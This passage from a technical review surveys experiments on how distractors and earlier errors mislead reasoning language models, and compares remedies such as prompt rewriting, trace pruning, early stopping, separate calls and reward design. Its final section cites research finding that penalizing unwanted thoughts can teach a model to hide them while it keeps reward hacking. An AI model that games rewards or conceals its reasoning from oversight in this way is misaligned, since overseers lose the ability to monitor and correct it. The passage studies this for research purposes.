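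In one multiplication, DeepSeek-R1 worked through the partial sums correctly until the last addition, 159,973,350,017,180 + 38,697,082. The correct sum is 159,973,388,714,262, but the model wrote 159,973,389,714,262, the altered number from the prompt.

Cui and colleagues measure the effect with a "compromising rate". If they altered $D_T$ digits and the model adopted $D_C$ of them, the rate for that problem is

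$$r = \frac{D_T}{2D_T - D_C}$$

The score is 0.5 if the model adopts none of the altered digits and 1 if it adopts all of them. On word problems with one altered digit, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi k1.5 and Doubao scored 1.00, while OpenAI's o1 scored 0.67 and o3-mini scored 0.50. These scores are rough because there were only six problems, and DeepSeek-R1 stopped without an answer on three of them. In the arithmetic tests, models tended to notice the error more often when more digits were wrong.

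Telling the models that their earlier thinking was wrong lowered DeepSeek-R1's score on the word problems only to 0.83 and left Kimi k1.5's and Doubao's scores at 1.00. When DeepSeek-R1's own reply began by stating that the earlier thinking was incorrect, the model resisted every time. This difference resembles the one between an instruction and an inserted "But wait", although the same opening made DeepSeek-R1 worse at multiplication.

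Earlier mistakes can also cause new ones, which *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* calls self-conditioning. In its task, the model keeps a running total. The prompt assigns a number to each of 100 words, and in every turn the user names a word whose number the model must add. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the total after both is 57. The experimenters rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier totals was wrong. They scored only whether the model updated the previous total correctly, so an inherited error didn't count against it.

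Ordinary models were less accurate at turn 100 when the history contained more errors. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect when the history was correct, but even they got worse as it filled with errors. The experimenters then read annotated failures of AI agents and judged that about 20% of the failures on GAIA (general assistant tasks), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) looked similar.

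Qwen3 models with thinking switched on didn't show the effect, even when every earlier total was wrong. Their traces didn't refer back to the old answers. This may be because of their reinforcement learning, or because the conversation kept only their earlier answers and not their earlier reasoning. Gemma 3 models still showed the effect when asked to reason step by step, but in that test the earlier reasoning stayed in the conversation.

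Reasoning models are more vulnerable when the context contains an entire failed solution. In *Contextual Drag*, they tended to make structurally similar errors even when the prompt labeled the earlier attempt as incorrect. The most advanced models were less affected, while gpt-oss-20b got worse as it repeatedly revised its own work. *Pigeonholing* (2026) found that more than 75% of seven models' wrong choices on a science test repeated a mistake already in the context, although the experimenters had picked those mistakes at random.

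### How a restated distractor differs from inserted text

The recovery experiments come closer to testing self-priming than most, because the model keeps reasoning after the inserted text. But that text is usually unrelated to the question, so the model can detect it by comparing it with the prompt. This check fails for the fruit riddle, because the 61% that the model copied really is in the prompt. High recovery rates from random paragraphs may therefore be weak evidence of how models handle restated distractors.

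An accurate restatement contains no mistake, so the model has less to recover from. The nearest equivalent in these experiments is probably the 10% version of the misdirecting texts, which begins by slightly misstating the question and stops long before the answer. It did less harm than the full version, which continues to a wrong conclusion. This fits the evidence that conclusions influence answers more than mentions do.

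The prompts in the recovery experiments also contained no distractors. When Rodionov and colleagues prompted models to do a final check, the check helped more and the models spent longer on it when the Shakespeare plays weren't in the prompt. Recovery may therefore be harder when the distractor is still in the prompt.

Doubt might even do harm in that situation. Von Recum and colleagues inserted text into traces that had been heading toward a right answer, so a model that doubted the insertion usually had good reasoning to return to. In the board-game question, by contrast, Claude Opus 4's doubts led it away from a correct answer.

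## Changing what the model reads before it answers

A system can change the text that a model reads instead of relying on the model to recover from a distractor. This requires no training. The system can edit the prompt before the model reasons, edit the trace while the model reasons, or change how the model receives the trace when it answers.

### Rewriting the prompt

The easiest change is to add an instruction, but instructions are unreliable. Rodionov and colleagues tried to stop irrelevant context from shortening traces by asking for maximum reasoning effort, in wording that DeepSeek uses for its V4 model. The instruction lengthened traces by a similar proportion with and without the irrelevant context, so the context still shortened them by about the same proportion as before.

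Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023), in *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)*, instead had the model rewrite the prompt to remove irrelevant or biased text, then answer from the new version alone. They tested this on LLaMA-2-70B-chat, a non-reasoning model from Meta. One problem asks how much candy Mary has and mentions that Max has 1000 more books than she does. Given the original prompt, the model put the 1000 into its equation and answered 328. When it rewrote the prompt, it left Max out and correctly answered 25.

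On GSM-IC problems with on-topic distractors, rewriting raised accuracy from 51.7% to 61.3%. An instruction to ignore irrelevant sentences made no consistent difference. Weston and Sukhbaatar also used trivia questions in which the user suggests or rejects an answer:

| What the model reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Question with the user's opinion | 62.8% |
| The same, with an instruction to answer without bias | 71.7% |
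| Original prompt and rewritten prompt together | 74.5% |
| Rewritten prompt only | 80.3% |
| Question that never had an opinion | 82.0% |

Rewriting recovered

$$\frac{80.3 - 62.8}{82.0 - 62.8} = 0.91$$

of the lost accuracy, but only 0.61 of it when the original stayed in the prompt, even though a label warned that the original might be biased. The rewritten prompt is a restatement of the useful parts only. It helped, but it didn't cancel the opinion beside it.

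Rewriting a long prompt is slow because the model has to copy everything that should be kept. Weaker models sometimes cut the copy short.

### Hiding text instead of rewriting it

*Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (Ho, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) builds on this idea but avoids the copying. The method divides a long context into numbered chunks of about 2,000 tokens. As the model works, it writes tags indicating whether it needs all the chunks, particular ones, or none. A program reads the tags and hides the other chunks from the model's attention. The question, the instructions and the model's own output always stay visible.

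When chunks they had judged unnecessary were hidden, Gemma-4-31B attended to 45.8% fewer tokens per response and Qwen-3.6-27B to 19.6% fewer over 15 sets of long-context questions. Their accuracy fell by 1.40 and 2.10 points, respectively. With the same prompt format but nothing hidden, they scored 1.93 and 2.05 points higher than with the chunks hidden, so hiding the chunks slightly reduced accuracy on average.

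That may be acceptable for a method meant to save computation, but it doesn't make the method a defense against distractors. The chunks would also be too large to separate the riddle from the fruits in the fruit question. And Ho and colleagues had to switch thinking off, because the models didn't follow the tag format inside their reasoning sections.

### When the filter is misled

Both methods rely on a model to judge what is relevant, and a distractor can mislead that judgment too. For math problems, Weston and Sukhbaatar asked the model to extract the text that is "related and useful". The 61% probability is about the fruits, and the question says "calculate", so a filter could easily keep it. A filter could also rewrite the riddle as a more misleading question, such as one asking for the expected number of fruits.

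The opposite error is deleting a fact the model needs. Suppose distractors lower a model's accuracy from 97% to 95%. A filter removes 80% of them but also deletes a necessary fact from 3% of prompts, making those answers wrong. Removing the distractors adds 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 points of accuracy, but deleting the facts subtracts about 2.9. The less distractors affect a model, the more accurate a filter has to be to help.

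*Contextual Drag* tested filtering on reasoning models, using wrong drafts as the harmful text. A single wrong draft lowered gpt-oss-20b's accuracy on a set of competition problems from 51.9% to 17.5%. Having the model filter or rewrite the drafts before solving the problem raised accuracy, but it stayed lower than with no draft.

Among responses that correctly rejected the draft, the Nemotron models did about as well as with no draft, or better, but gpt-oss-20b still did much worse. A filter therefore has to remove the bad text, since a model may still be influenced by text it has correctly judged to be wrong.

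*When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* simulated a perfect filter on six models, using datasets that mark which paragraphs support the answer. Removing all the other paragraphs before the model wrote its trace raised accuracy by 2.8 to 5.9 points on HotpotQA and by 9.3 to 14.5 points on MuSiQue. The MuSiQue figures exclude questions where a length limit had cut a supporting paragraph from the full prompt. A real filter would probably help less because it would not have these markings.

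### Deciding which steps of a trace to drop

If restated distractors do harm, deleting them from the trace should help. Pruning methods delete parts of traces, but they select unnecessary steps, which may not be the harmful ones.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, call a trace sufficient if it leads to the correct answer, and a step necessary if the answer tends to go wrong without it. Their procedure works on a finished trace:

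1. Check whether the trace leads to the correct answer. If it doesn't, stop.
2. Take the first step and replace it with one that has a different meaning.
3. Have a model continue from the replacement $k$ times.
4. Have another model score each continuation on whether it is sound, giving $V_1, \dots, V_k$.
5. Keep the original step if its necessity score is above a chosen threshold, and otherwise drop it. Then move on to the next step.

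The necessity score is

$$1 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} V_i$$

Suppose a trace repeats the fruit riddle, dismisses it and answers 2. The procedure replaces the sentence about the 61%, and nine of ten continuations are still sound. If each sound continuation scores 1 and the other scores 0, the necessity score is 0.1, and a threshold of 0.5 would remove the sentence, even though it had done no harm. If the model had instead multiplied by 0.61 and answered 1, the procedure would have stopped at the first check, so it can clean up only traces that reached the right answer despite a distractor.

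It also requires knowing the correct answer in advance and generating many continuations. DeepSeek-R1's traces on AIME problems averaged about 158 steps, so even five continuations per step would mean nearly 800 per trace.

The procedure shortened Qwen-2.5-72B's solutions on GSM8K from an average of 114 tokens to 27, while accuracy rose from 90.0% to 97.0%. The first check requires the correct answers, so a system without them can't count on this gain. Yu and colleagues also ran a fairer test, using the pruned traces as worked examples in the prompt for new problems. Compared with unpruned examples, the pruned ones raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy on MATH-500 from 93.2% to 96.2% with less than a quarter of the tokens, but lowered Qwen-2.5-72B's from 84.0% to 81.2%.

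### Pruning while the model reasons

Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Think Clearly*, prune an unfinished trace without knowing the answer. They use the model's attention to estimate which steps matter:

1. After every 200 tokens or so, a program interrupts the model with a text that begins "Time is up" and asks for a one-sentence summary, followed by the marker that ends reasoning.
2. The program measures how much attention that marker gives to each earlier token of the trace.
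3. It divides the trace into steps at words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", and averages the attention within each step.
4. Starting with the step that received the least attention, it deletes the least-attended tokens from the model's memory until it reaches a fixed quota.
5. It removes the interruption, and the model continues.

Pruning raised the average accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek R1's outputs from 57.9% to 63.4% across six sets of math problems. Some of these sets are small, and the rise from 75.0% to 82.5% on AMC2023 is three problems out of 40. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, the model solved seven without pruning, eleven with it, and ten when the program deleted tokens at random. Using attention scores to choose which tokens to delete may therefore explain little of the gain on that set.

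In *Free()*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried the same method on Qwen3-8B, and average accuracy on six harder sets fell from 44.2% to 37.7%. The deletions broke up the reasoning, and the model got stuck in loops. The model's traces averaged about 17,500 tokens, whereas Choi and colleagues had capped outputs at 8,192.

Zheng and colleagues then asked models to identify the useless passages themselves, without training them to do so. Accuracy rose by 1.5 points for Qwen3-8B and 2.0 for a 30-billion-parameter model, but fell by 1.7 for one with 235 billion. Using Gemini-2.5-Pro as the pruner worked somewhat better for the two larger models, though it often deleted useful clues that the reasoning model then had to work out again.

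Removing most of the text in a trace can have little effect on accuracy. *Reasoning Denoiser* (2026) removed about 70% of the text in Qwen3-8B's traces on mathematics problems and had the model answer from the rest. Accuracy was 80.0%, compared with 81.4% for the full traces.

None of these pruning experiments added distractors to the prompt. They measured length and accuracy on ordinary questions, mostly mathematics. The synthetic problems by Yang and colleagues would be a suitable test. On the five-step problems, Grok-3-Beta got 43% of steps right with one distractor and 19% with fifteen. Pruning the trace would still leave the distractors in the prompt, where the model could read and restate them again.

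### Stopping early

Claude Opus 4 reached the right answer to the board-game question twice before it multiplied 13 by 2, so stopping it before that multiplication would have preserved the right answer. Early-stopping methods try to stop a model once it has reached the right answer. DEER prompts the model for a trial answer whenever it writes "Wait" and ends the reasoning if the model is confident enough in that answer. DynaSoR prompts for trial answers at regular intervals and ends the reasoning once they agree. Both methods do this by inserting the marker that ends reasoning.

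The marker doesn't always work. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, found that models sometimes carry on reasoning in the part of the output meant for the answer, and later write a second end marker of their own. Averaged over five question sets, this happened in the following share of responses:

| Model | DEER | DynaSoR |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 2.2% | 2.5% |
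| Qwen3-14B | 1.3% | 2.8% |
| R1-Distill-14B | 16.3% | 28.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 33.9% | 22.8% |

On one mathematics set, R1-Distill-14B never wrote extra text before a second marker when it had ended its reasoning by itself. It rarely did so when the stop removed less than a fifth of the trace, but did so about 40% of the time when the stop removed more than nine tenths. The extra text looks like a continuation of the trace. It often contains "Wait", which the text after the second marker almost never does, and it tends to be longer when the stop has removed more reasoning.

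Koh and colleagues suspected that the models' attention to the inserted marker was too weak, so they strengthened it. This reduced the problem sharply, which supports their explanation. But accuracy fell from 91.9% to 79.8% among the 99 mathematics responses in which R1-Distill-14B had resumed reasoning, apparently because some of them needed the extra reasoning. Accuracy rose from 86.3% to 89.5% among the other 401, so overall accuracy barely changed.

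The tests covered mathematics and science questions without added distractors. With a distractor, early stopping could help or hurt. It helps if the model is confident that the answer is 2 before it returns to the percentages, but if the model multiplies by 0.61 first and is confident in the result, stopping removes its chance to reconsider.

### Steering attention to the question

*Self-Anchor* (Zhang, Tian and Zhang, 2025) changes how strongly parts of the text affect the next token, without changing the text itself. The model alternates between writing a step of a plan and carrying it out. While the model carries out a step, a program strengthens the influence of the original question and that step of the plan.

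To do this, the program compares the model's scores for each possible next token with the scores it would give if the selected text were hidden:

$$\text{steered} = \omega \cdot \text{original} + (1-\omega) \cdot \text{hidden}$$

When $\omega$ is above 1, this exaggerates the difference the selected text makes. If a token scores 3 normally and 1 with the question hidden, $\omega = 1.5$ raises its score to 4. The program adjusts $\omega$ at each step according to the model's confidence.

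Six ordinary models scored higher with this method than with plain step-by-step prompting on all six benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 61.9% to 76.7%. Having the model reread the question is a remedy closer to the echoes that Hao and colleagues studied. It lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy to 57.7% but helped some other models.

The benchmarks didn't include added distractors, and the method may be badly suited to them. In the fruit question, the selected text would include the riddle. If the riddle makes "0.61" a more likely next token, steering would make it even more likely. Selecting only the apple and the orange would avoid this, but the system would again have to identify what is relevant.

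### Giving the model its trace in a separate request

For the stale-trace conflicts, *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* compares two ways of presenting the completed trace at the answer step. In continuation, the trace sits in the model's own reasoning section. The other method is a separate call, a new request with thinking switched off, in which the user's message contains the question, the trace and the evidence, in that order.

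The separate call made models follow the current evidence 29.9 to 60.6 percentage points more often. It differs from continuation in several ways at once, so the researchers also ran it with the evidence before the trace. The table shows how often each model followed the evidence:

| Model and dataset | Continuation | Separate call, trace last | Separate call, evidence last |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, HotpotQA | 24.0% | 70.8% | 78.0% |
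| Gemma4-E4B, HotpotQA | 13.6% | 37.8% | 74.2% |
| Qwen3-14B, HotpotQA | 14.1% | 28.8% | 60.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b, MuSiQue | 11.8% | 41.8% | 62.1% |
| Gemma4-E4B, MuSiQue | 9.5% | 22.9% | 59.5% |
| Qwen3-14B, MuSiQue | 10.7% | 13.5% | 40.7% |

For Gemma4-E4B and Qwen3-14B, the order of the inputs explains 60–91% of the difference between continuation and the separate call. These models tend to follow whichever source comes last, much as models in other experiments followed an answer line at the end of a solution. For gpt-oss-20b, order explains less than half. Most of its improvement comes from moving the trace out of the reasoning section and changing the instruction, two changes the experiment didn't test separately.

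Labeling the trace in the separate call as the model's own earlier reasoning raised evidence-following by another 3.2 to 7.7 points, although one might expect the label to make the model rely on the trace more.

Distractors weaken the remedy. When the researchers put the distractor paragraphs back beside the evidence, Qwen3-14B followed the evidence in 45.5% of the HotpotQA conflicts, down from 60.1%, and gpt-oss-20b did so in 41.3% of the MuSiQue conflicts, down from 62.1%.

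### Checking the trace or reasoning again

The researchers tried two other corrections with Qwen3-14B, again without distractor paragraphs. In the first, they left the trace in the reasoning section and instructed the model to check it against the evidence and follow the evidence if they disagreed. In the second, the model reasoned afresh, with the old trace presented as notes that might be outdated or wrong. On HotpotQA, the results were:

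| Correction | Follows trace | Follows evidence | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (continuation) | 72.2% | 14.1% | 76.8 |
| Instruction to verify | 73.6% | 12.9% | 77.0 |
| Renewed reasoning | 4.4% | 86.6% | 145.4 |

Judging by the token counts, which include the original trace, the instruction may have failed because the model had to answer immediately and had no room to write out a check. The experiment is therefore a weak test of verification in general, but it shows that a system shouldn't rely on adding such an instruction at the last moment.

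Renewed reasoning came close to the 90.2% accuracy of the model's original reasoning on the same evidence, using about twice the tokens. This seems to conflict with *Contextual Drag*, where models kept making errors like those in drafts the prompt had labeled wrong. But those drafts were full solutions to difficult problems, while here the old notes were about 68 tokens long and the model could look up the answer in a few paragraphs.

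### Rewriting a trace that distractors produced

The same study also tested repairs for traces that a model had written from distractor paragraphs alone. One repair supplied the correct evidence but kept the old trace. The other discarded the trace and had the model write a new one from the correct evidence. On 1,578 HotpotQA questions that gpt-oss-20b had got wrong in both setups, they fixed the following share of the answers:

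| Repair | Continuation | Separate call |
|---|---|---|
| Correct evidence, old trace | 4.1% | 32.4% |
| Correct evidence, new trace | 49.8% | 49.7% |

Once the old trace is gone, how the model receives its trace no longer matters. This further supports the view that a bad trace itself influences the answer. But these traces came from prompts that didn't contain the evidence, so missing information, rather than distraction, probably caused many of the errors.

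The more realistic failures are those where the model had both the evidence and the distractors. For gpt-oss-20b under continuation on HotpotQA, most of these answers stayed wrong even when the model wrote a new trace without the distractors, which fixed 17.3% of them. Removing the distractors after the trace fixed 5.1%.

Both figures depend on annotations that mark the supporting paragraphs. A deployed system doesn't have these annotations, so it would need a filter to choose the evidence, which carries the risks described above.

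### Costs and side effects

A remedy also should not reduce accuracy when the trace is already good. When the trace and the evidence agreed, the separate call lowered accuracy by at most 1.9 points for gpt-oss-20b and Gemma4-E4B, and raised it for Qwen3-14B. The harm can be larger when the trace is right and the evidence is poor, because a model that follows the evidence it is given more readily will also follow distractors more readily. To test this, the researchers gave models a trace written from the correct paragraphs, then replaced those paragraphs with distractors. On HotpotQA, gpt-oss-20b lost 5.1 points under continuation and 7.4 with a separate call, while Gemma4-E4B lost 1.0 and 10.3 points, respectively.

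| Remedy | Extra cost | Needed in advance | Harm to good answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the prompt | A copy of everything the model keeps | The question | Can delete needed facts |
| Hiding chunks | Longer outputs, but less to attend to | Nothing | 1.4–2.1 points on average |
| Sufficiency and necessity pruning | Many continuations per step | The correct answer | 2.8 points in one test of pruned examples |
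| Attention-based pruning | Regular interruptions | A deletion quota | 6.6 points on average for Qwen3-8B |
| Early stopping | Trial answers, but usually shorter traces | A stopping rule | Can cut off reasoning the model needs |
| Attention steering | A second set of scores for each token | Which text to strengthen | No losses against plain prompting in the published averages |
| Separate call | One more short request | Nothing | Up to 1.9 points, and more with poor evidence |
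| Renewed reasoning | About twice the tokens | Nothing | None found for Qwen3-14B |
| Rewriting from marked evidence | A new trace | Which paragraphs are relevant | Not applicable without the markings |

Renewed reasoning has the best results among the remedies that need no advance knowledge, but it was tested on clean evidence. With the fruit question, the model would reread the riddle on its second attempt and could repeat its mistake. Only prompt rewriting has shown a clear gain on prompts with added distractors, and that result comes from a 2023 model without reasoning training. *Lost in the Noise* also tested prompting and context engineering on NoisyBench, and the next section compares those methods with training.

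These remedies could also help test self-priming. A program could delete every restatement of the riddle as soon as the model writes it, and delete harmless sentences as a control. The pruning methods already do most of what this requires, but they choose sentences by necessity or attention, not by whether the sentence repeats a distractor.

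## Training models to leave distractors alone

Developers can also train the model to ignore distractors, so that it needs no filter when it answers. Rewarding right answers, short traces, or traces that never mention the 61% could each teach the model a different habit.

### What each training signal rewards

The main signals fit into one formula:

$$R = w_I I + w_C C - w_L L + w_T T$$

Each $w$ is a weight that the developer chooses, and it is zero for a signal that the developer leaves out.

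- $I$ stands for imitation. It is the average log-probability that the model assigns to the tokens of a good trace, which a person or another model has written. Training on this term alone is supervised fine-tuning.
- $C$ is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Some developers use a finer scale. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026), for instance, rewards the share of five criteria that an answer meets.
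- $L$ is the length of the trace.
- $T$ is a score for the content of the trace, usually from a second model that acts as a judge. It can reward something useful, such as a quotation of the relevant sentence, or punish something unwanted, such as a mention of the riddle.

The imitation term scores a ready-made text, while the other terms score what the model writes itself, so they can be used for reinforcement learning. A common method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). In GRPO, the model answers the same question several times, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

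The model learns only from differences between attempts in the same group. If every attempt at the fruit question ends in 2, $C$ is the same for all of them, so the model learns nothing from $C$ about whether to repeat the riddle.

### NoisyInstruct and a reward for quoting

*Lost in the Noise* compares several of these signals. Its researchers built a training set called NoisyInstruct from questions in a dataset that NVIDIA released for training language models. They added random documents, random chats and hard negatives, as in NoisyBench, but took them from different sources. They also generated hints, which are encyclopedia-style texts that help with a question without giving the answer. Each prompt contains a question, either alone or with a hint, a distractor or both.

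The researchers then tried four approaches on three models. The first was prompting with a format designed for finding facts in long contexts. The second was supervised fine-tuning, which taught the model to produce the answer together with the helpful text. The third was reinforcement learning with an outcome reward, which scored the final answer and its format. The fourth added a rationale-aware reward (RARE) to the outcome reward.

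For RARE, the model copies or paraphrases helpful information into a marked section of its output. A judge model compares this section with the stored reference text and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. The judge is gpt-oss-20b according to the main text but gpt-oss-120b according to the appendix.

The average scores, again harmonic means over the 11 datasets, were:

| Model and distractor | Untrained | Prompting | Fine-tuning | Outcome reward | Outcome reward and RARE |
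|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, random documents | 35.7 | 34.8 | 21.2 | 38.1 | 44.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, random chat | 34.8 | 32.6 | 21.7 | 39.2 | 40.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, hard negatives | 24.6 | 25.0 | 16.7 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, random documents | 11.6 | 12.0 | 8.9 | 19.5 | 23.9 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, random chat | 23.0 | 16.7 | 17.4 | 21.6 | 26.5 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, hard negatives | 6.3 | 14.4 | 14.7 | 23.4 | 25.6 |
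| Qwen3-30B-A3B, random documents | 45.5 | 45.6 | 32.1 | 46.2 | 47.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, random chat | 49.4 | 48.6 | 34.6 | 50.3 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, hard negatives | 41.6 | 42.2 | 27.5 | 42.3 | 44.4 |

(The published average for RARE in the first row is higher, but the eleven scores behind it have a harmonic mean of 44.7.)

RARE comes first in every row, though its lead over the outcome reward is often only one or two points. In the first row the lead is 6.6 points, and most of it comes from one dataset, the logic test BBEH-Mini, where the score rises from 15.9 to 33.4. If that score had stayed at 15.9, RARE's average would be 39.4.

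Fine-tuning lowered the average in eight of the nine rows. It raised the average only for R1-Distill-Llama-8B with hard negatives, and that gain nearly disappears without TauBench Retail, where scores are close to zero. On the other ten datasets, the harmonic mean is 20.3 before fine-tuning and 20.4 after. Reinforcement learning still helps on those ten, raising the mean to 32.1 with the outcome reward and 34.4 with RARE.

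The researchers also tested three context-engineering methods. One refines the prompt, one keeps notes in an external memory, and one organizes the context into a playbook. None improved robustness much. They sometimes removed only part of the distracting text and sometimes removed facts that the model needed.

### How far to trust the gains

The untrained scores for Qwen3-4B are a problem because they are lower in this comparison than in NoisyBench's main results. In the main results it averaged 32.7 with hard negatives, almost as high as the 33.4 it reached here after training with RARE. The gap between the untrained scores is widest on AIME25, the competition mathematics test, where the model scored 59.3 in the main results and 14.4 here, which RARE raised to 25.5. *Lost in the Noise* doesn't explain why the untrained scores differ. A tighter limit on output length could be the cause,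 because these problems need long traces. The comparison between methods may still be fair if they all ran under the same limit, but it would then describe a model working well below its ability. R1-Distill-Llama-8B's untrained scores are the same in both tables.

Training with RARE also raised scores on prompts without distractors, so some of the improvement on noisy prompts may come from getting better at the tasks in general. Comparing how much accuracy each trained model loses when distractors are added would isolate resistance to distractors.

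The share of distracted traces fell steadily during RARE training, while the outcome reward rose. *Lost in the Noise* plots this as a curve but gives no numbers in the text, and concludes that RARE works by reducing confusion. This is plausible, but the two trends happened at the same time, and a model that improves for some other reason might also write fewer distracted traces.

For R1-Distill-Llama-8B with hard negatives, adding RARE lowered the score on all three document datasets (from 34.3 to 30.3 on Musique, for example) but raised it on the social bias test BBQ from 58.1 to 69.3. This is unexpected, because a reward for quoting useful text should help most when the answer is in a document.

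*Lost in the Noise* attributes the failure of fine-tuning to catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old abilities as it learns new ones. But Yang and colleagues made models more robust by training them on synthetic arithmetic problems with difficult distractors, and the improvement extended to problems unlike the training set. Continued pretraining worked better than LoRA, a method that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports a gain of more than 50 points on difficult distractors from fine-tuning followed by training on preferences between responses. Imitation can evidently teach a model to resist distractors, at least when the training examples are similar to the test problems.

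### Rewarding the right quotation doesn't punish the wrong one

RARE rewards a model for repeating the reference text but does not penalize it for repeating distractors. Suppose the reference text for the fruit question is "You have an apple and an orange." A trace that quotes this sentence and answers 2 earns the full reward, even if it also copies the riddle five times. So RARE's success is not evidence that copying the riddle is harmful. It fits better with Hao and colleagues' finding that echoing the question can help, since RARE trains models to echo selectively.

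A test in *LongR* (2026) suggests that training a model to quote useful text neither increases nor reduces how often it quotes distractors. The method rewards a model for consulting a long document. In the test, one fact is hidden in a large amount of other text, and every citation of anything but that fact counts as a distractor. At every document length, the trained model cited distractors about as often as a model trained only on final answers.

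### Shorter traces

A length penalty needs no judge or reference text, and it would presumably remove some repetitions of distractors along with other text. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) compared three versions in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*.

ThinkPrune cuts each training attempt off at a fixed number of tokens and rewards it only if what remains contains the correct answer. L1 puts a target length $b$ in the prompt and rewards an output of $n$ tokens with

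$$R = C - \alpha\,|b - n|$$

so that missing the target in either direction costs something. The third method, GLP, compares attempt $i$ with the other attempts at the same question:

$$\lambda_i = 0.5 - \frac{n_i - n_{\min}}{n_{\max} - n_{\min}}$$

The shortest attempt gets $\lambda_i = 0.5$ and the longest gets $\lambda_i = -0.5$. GLP adds a multiple of $\lambda_i$ to the reward, but gives wrong answers no bonus for being short.

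None of the three looks at what the trace is about. Lewis-Lim and colleagues used them to train three small reasoning models on competition mathematics, then gave the models medical questions with a misleading cue. The cue was either "Most of your colleagues believe that A is the correct answer" or a claim that doctors most frequently choose A, where A was wrong. The table shows by how many percentage points each cue raised the rate of the cued answer:

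| Model and cue | Before training | ThinkPrune | GLP | L1, 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, colleagues | 33 | 35 | 35 | 39 |
| Qwen3-8B, frequency | 37 | 42 | 40 | 38 |
| Olmo3-7B, colleagues | 23 | 26 | 33 | 32 |
| Olmo3-7B, frequency | 25 | 28 | 39 | 35 |
| Qwen3-4B, colleagues | 21 | 24 | 26 | 31 |
| Qwen3-4B, frequency | 21 | 25 | 23 | 26 |

The cues did not weaken in any of these cases, or with the larger L1 budgets tested. With only 150 questions, differences of a few points may be noise, but the 14-point rise for Olmo3-7B under GLP probably isn't. Cues about what the user would like to hear had about the same effect as before in 22 of 26 comparisons and a somewhat smaller effect in the other four. In these models, the penalties reduced token use but did not generally make misleading cues less effective.

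Plain distractors could behave differently, and there is less evidence about them. The closest test uses questions whose accompanying text doesn't contain the answer, so the model should say that it can't answer. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran this test on models with shortened traces. L1 training raised Qwen3-8B's score from 75.8% to 79.0% in one version and 76.2% in another. It lowered the score of a model with 1.5 billion parameters from 51.0% to 34.6% and 36.6%. The smaller model may have lost the reasoning it needed to notice that the answer was missing.

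The loss in ordinary accuracy varies just as much. In *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026), a length penalty cut a 1-billion-parameter model's GSM8K solutions from 78 tokens to 29, while accuracy fell from 53.9% to 35.6%. But in *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) cut output length by more than 70% with higher accuracy than earlier methods. They used simple truncation, as ThinkPrune does, and attribute the earlier losses to poor optimization.

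Trace length is a crude signal. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) points out that a short trace may mean the task was obvious or the model guessed, and a long one may contain repetition or a step the model needed. An exact length target can even encourage repetition.

A length penalty may also shorten the wrong part of the reasoning and leave late detours like Claude Opus 4's in the board-game question. In *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (2026), an ordinary length penalty did little to change how many times the model returned to an earlier answer. Training on edited versions of the model's correct traces reduced these returns, and most of the text it removed came after the answer first appeared.

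*Not All Tokens Matter* (2026), which first appeared in June 2025, proposes a more selective penalty that applies only to tokens that contribute little to the final answer. This penalty might remove the wrong restatements of distractors. It would remove a restatement that the model ignores, because it contributes nothing to the answer, but could leave one that steers the answer, because that one would count as important.

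### Penalizing mentions

A developer could instead penalize the repetition itself by setting $T$ to −1 whenever the trace mentions the distractor. If self-priming is real, this should reduce errors. The penalty is also easy to automate when the developer added the distractors and so knows what to search for.

The argument against it is that the penalty acts on the mention, and the influence can remain when the mention has gone. Take a reward of $C + 0.5\,T$ and four possible traces for the fruit question:

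| What the trace does | Answer | $C$ | $T$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never uses or mentions the riddle | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Mentions the riddle and dismisses it | 2 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Mentions the riddle and uses it | 1 | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Uses the riddle without mentioning it | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a group of attempts contains both right and wrong answers, the reward still favors the right ones. But if every attempt is wrong, $C$ is the same for all of them, so only the penalty determines which ones the training reinforces, and it favors attempts that use the riddle silently over those that use it openly. If every attempt is right, the penalty discourages the model from explicitly dismissing the riddle, although one of the DRIFTLENS training methods taught models to do that, and they became less distracted.

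Evidence suggests that models can learn this kind of silence. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) summarizes a finding by Baker and colleagues (2025) that penalizing unwanted thoughts can teach a model to hide them while it continues to misbehave. OpenAI therefore put no direct training pressure on the reasoning traces of its gpt-oss models.

The analogy with distractors is imperfect because the misbehavior in that research was reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the task as intended. Training could therefore reinforce the behavior while removing only the evidence of it. Miscounting fruit earns no reward, so rewarding correct answers discourages the error itself. Hidden reliance on the extra material seems more likely where following it sometimes earns reward, for example if many of the hints in the training prompts are right, or where nobody can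 check the answer.

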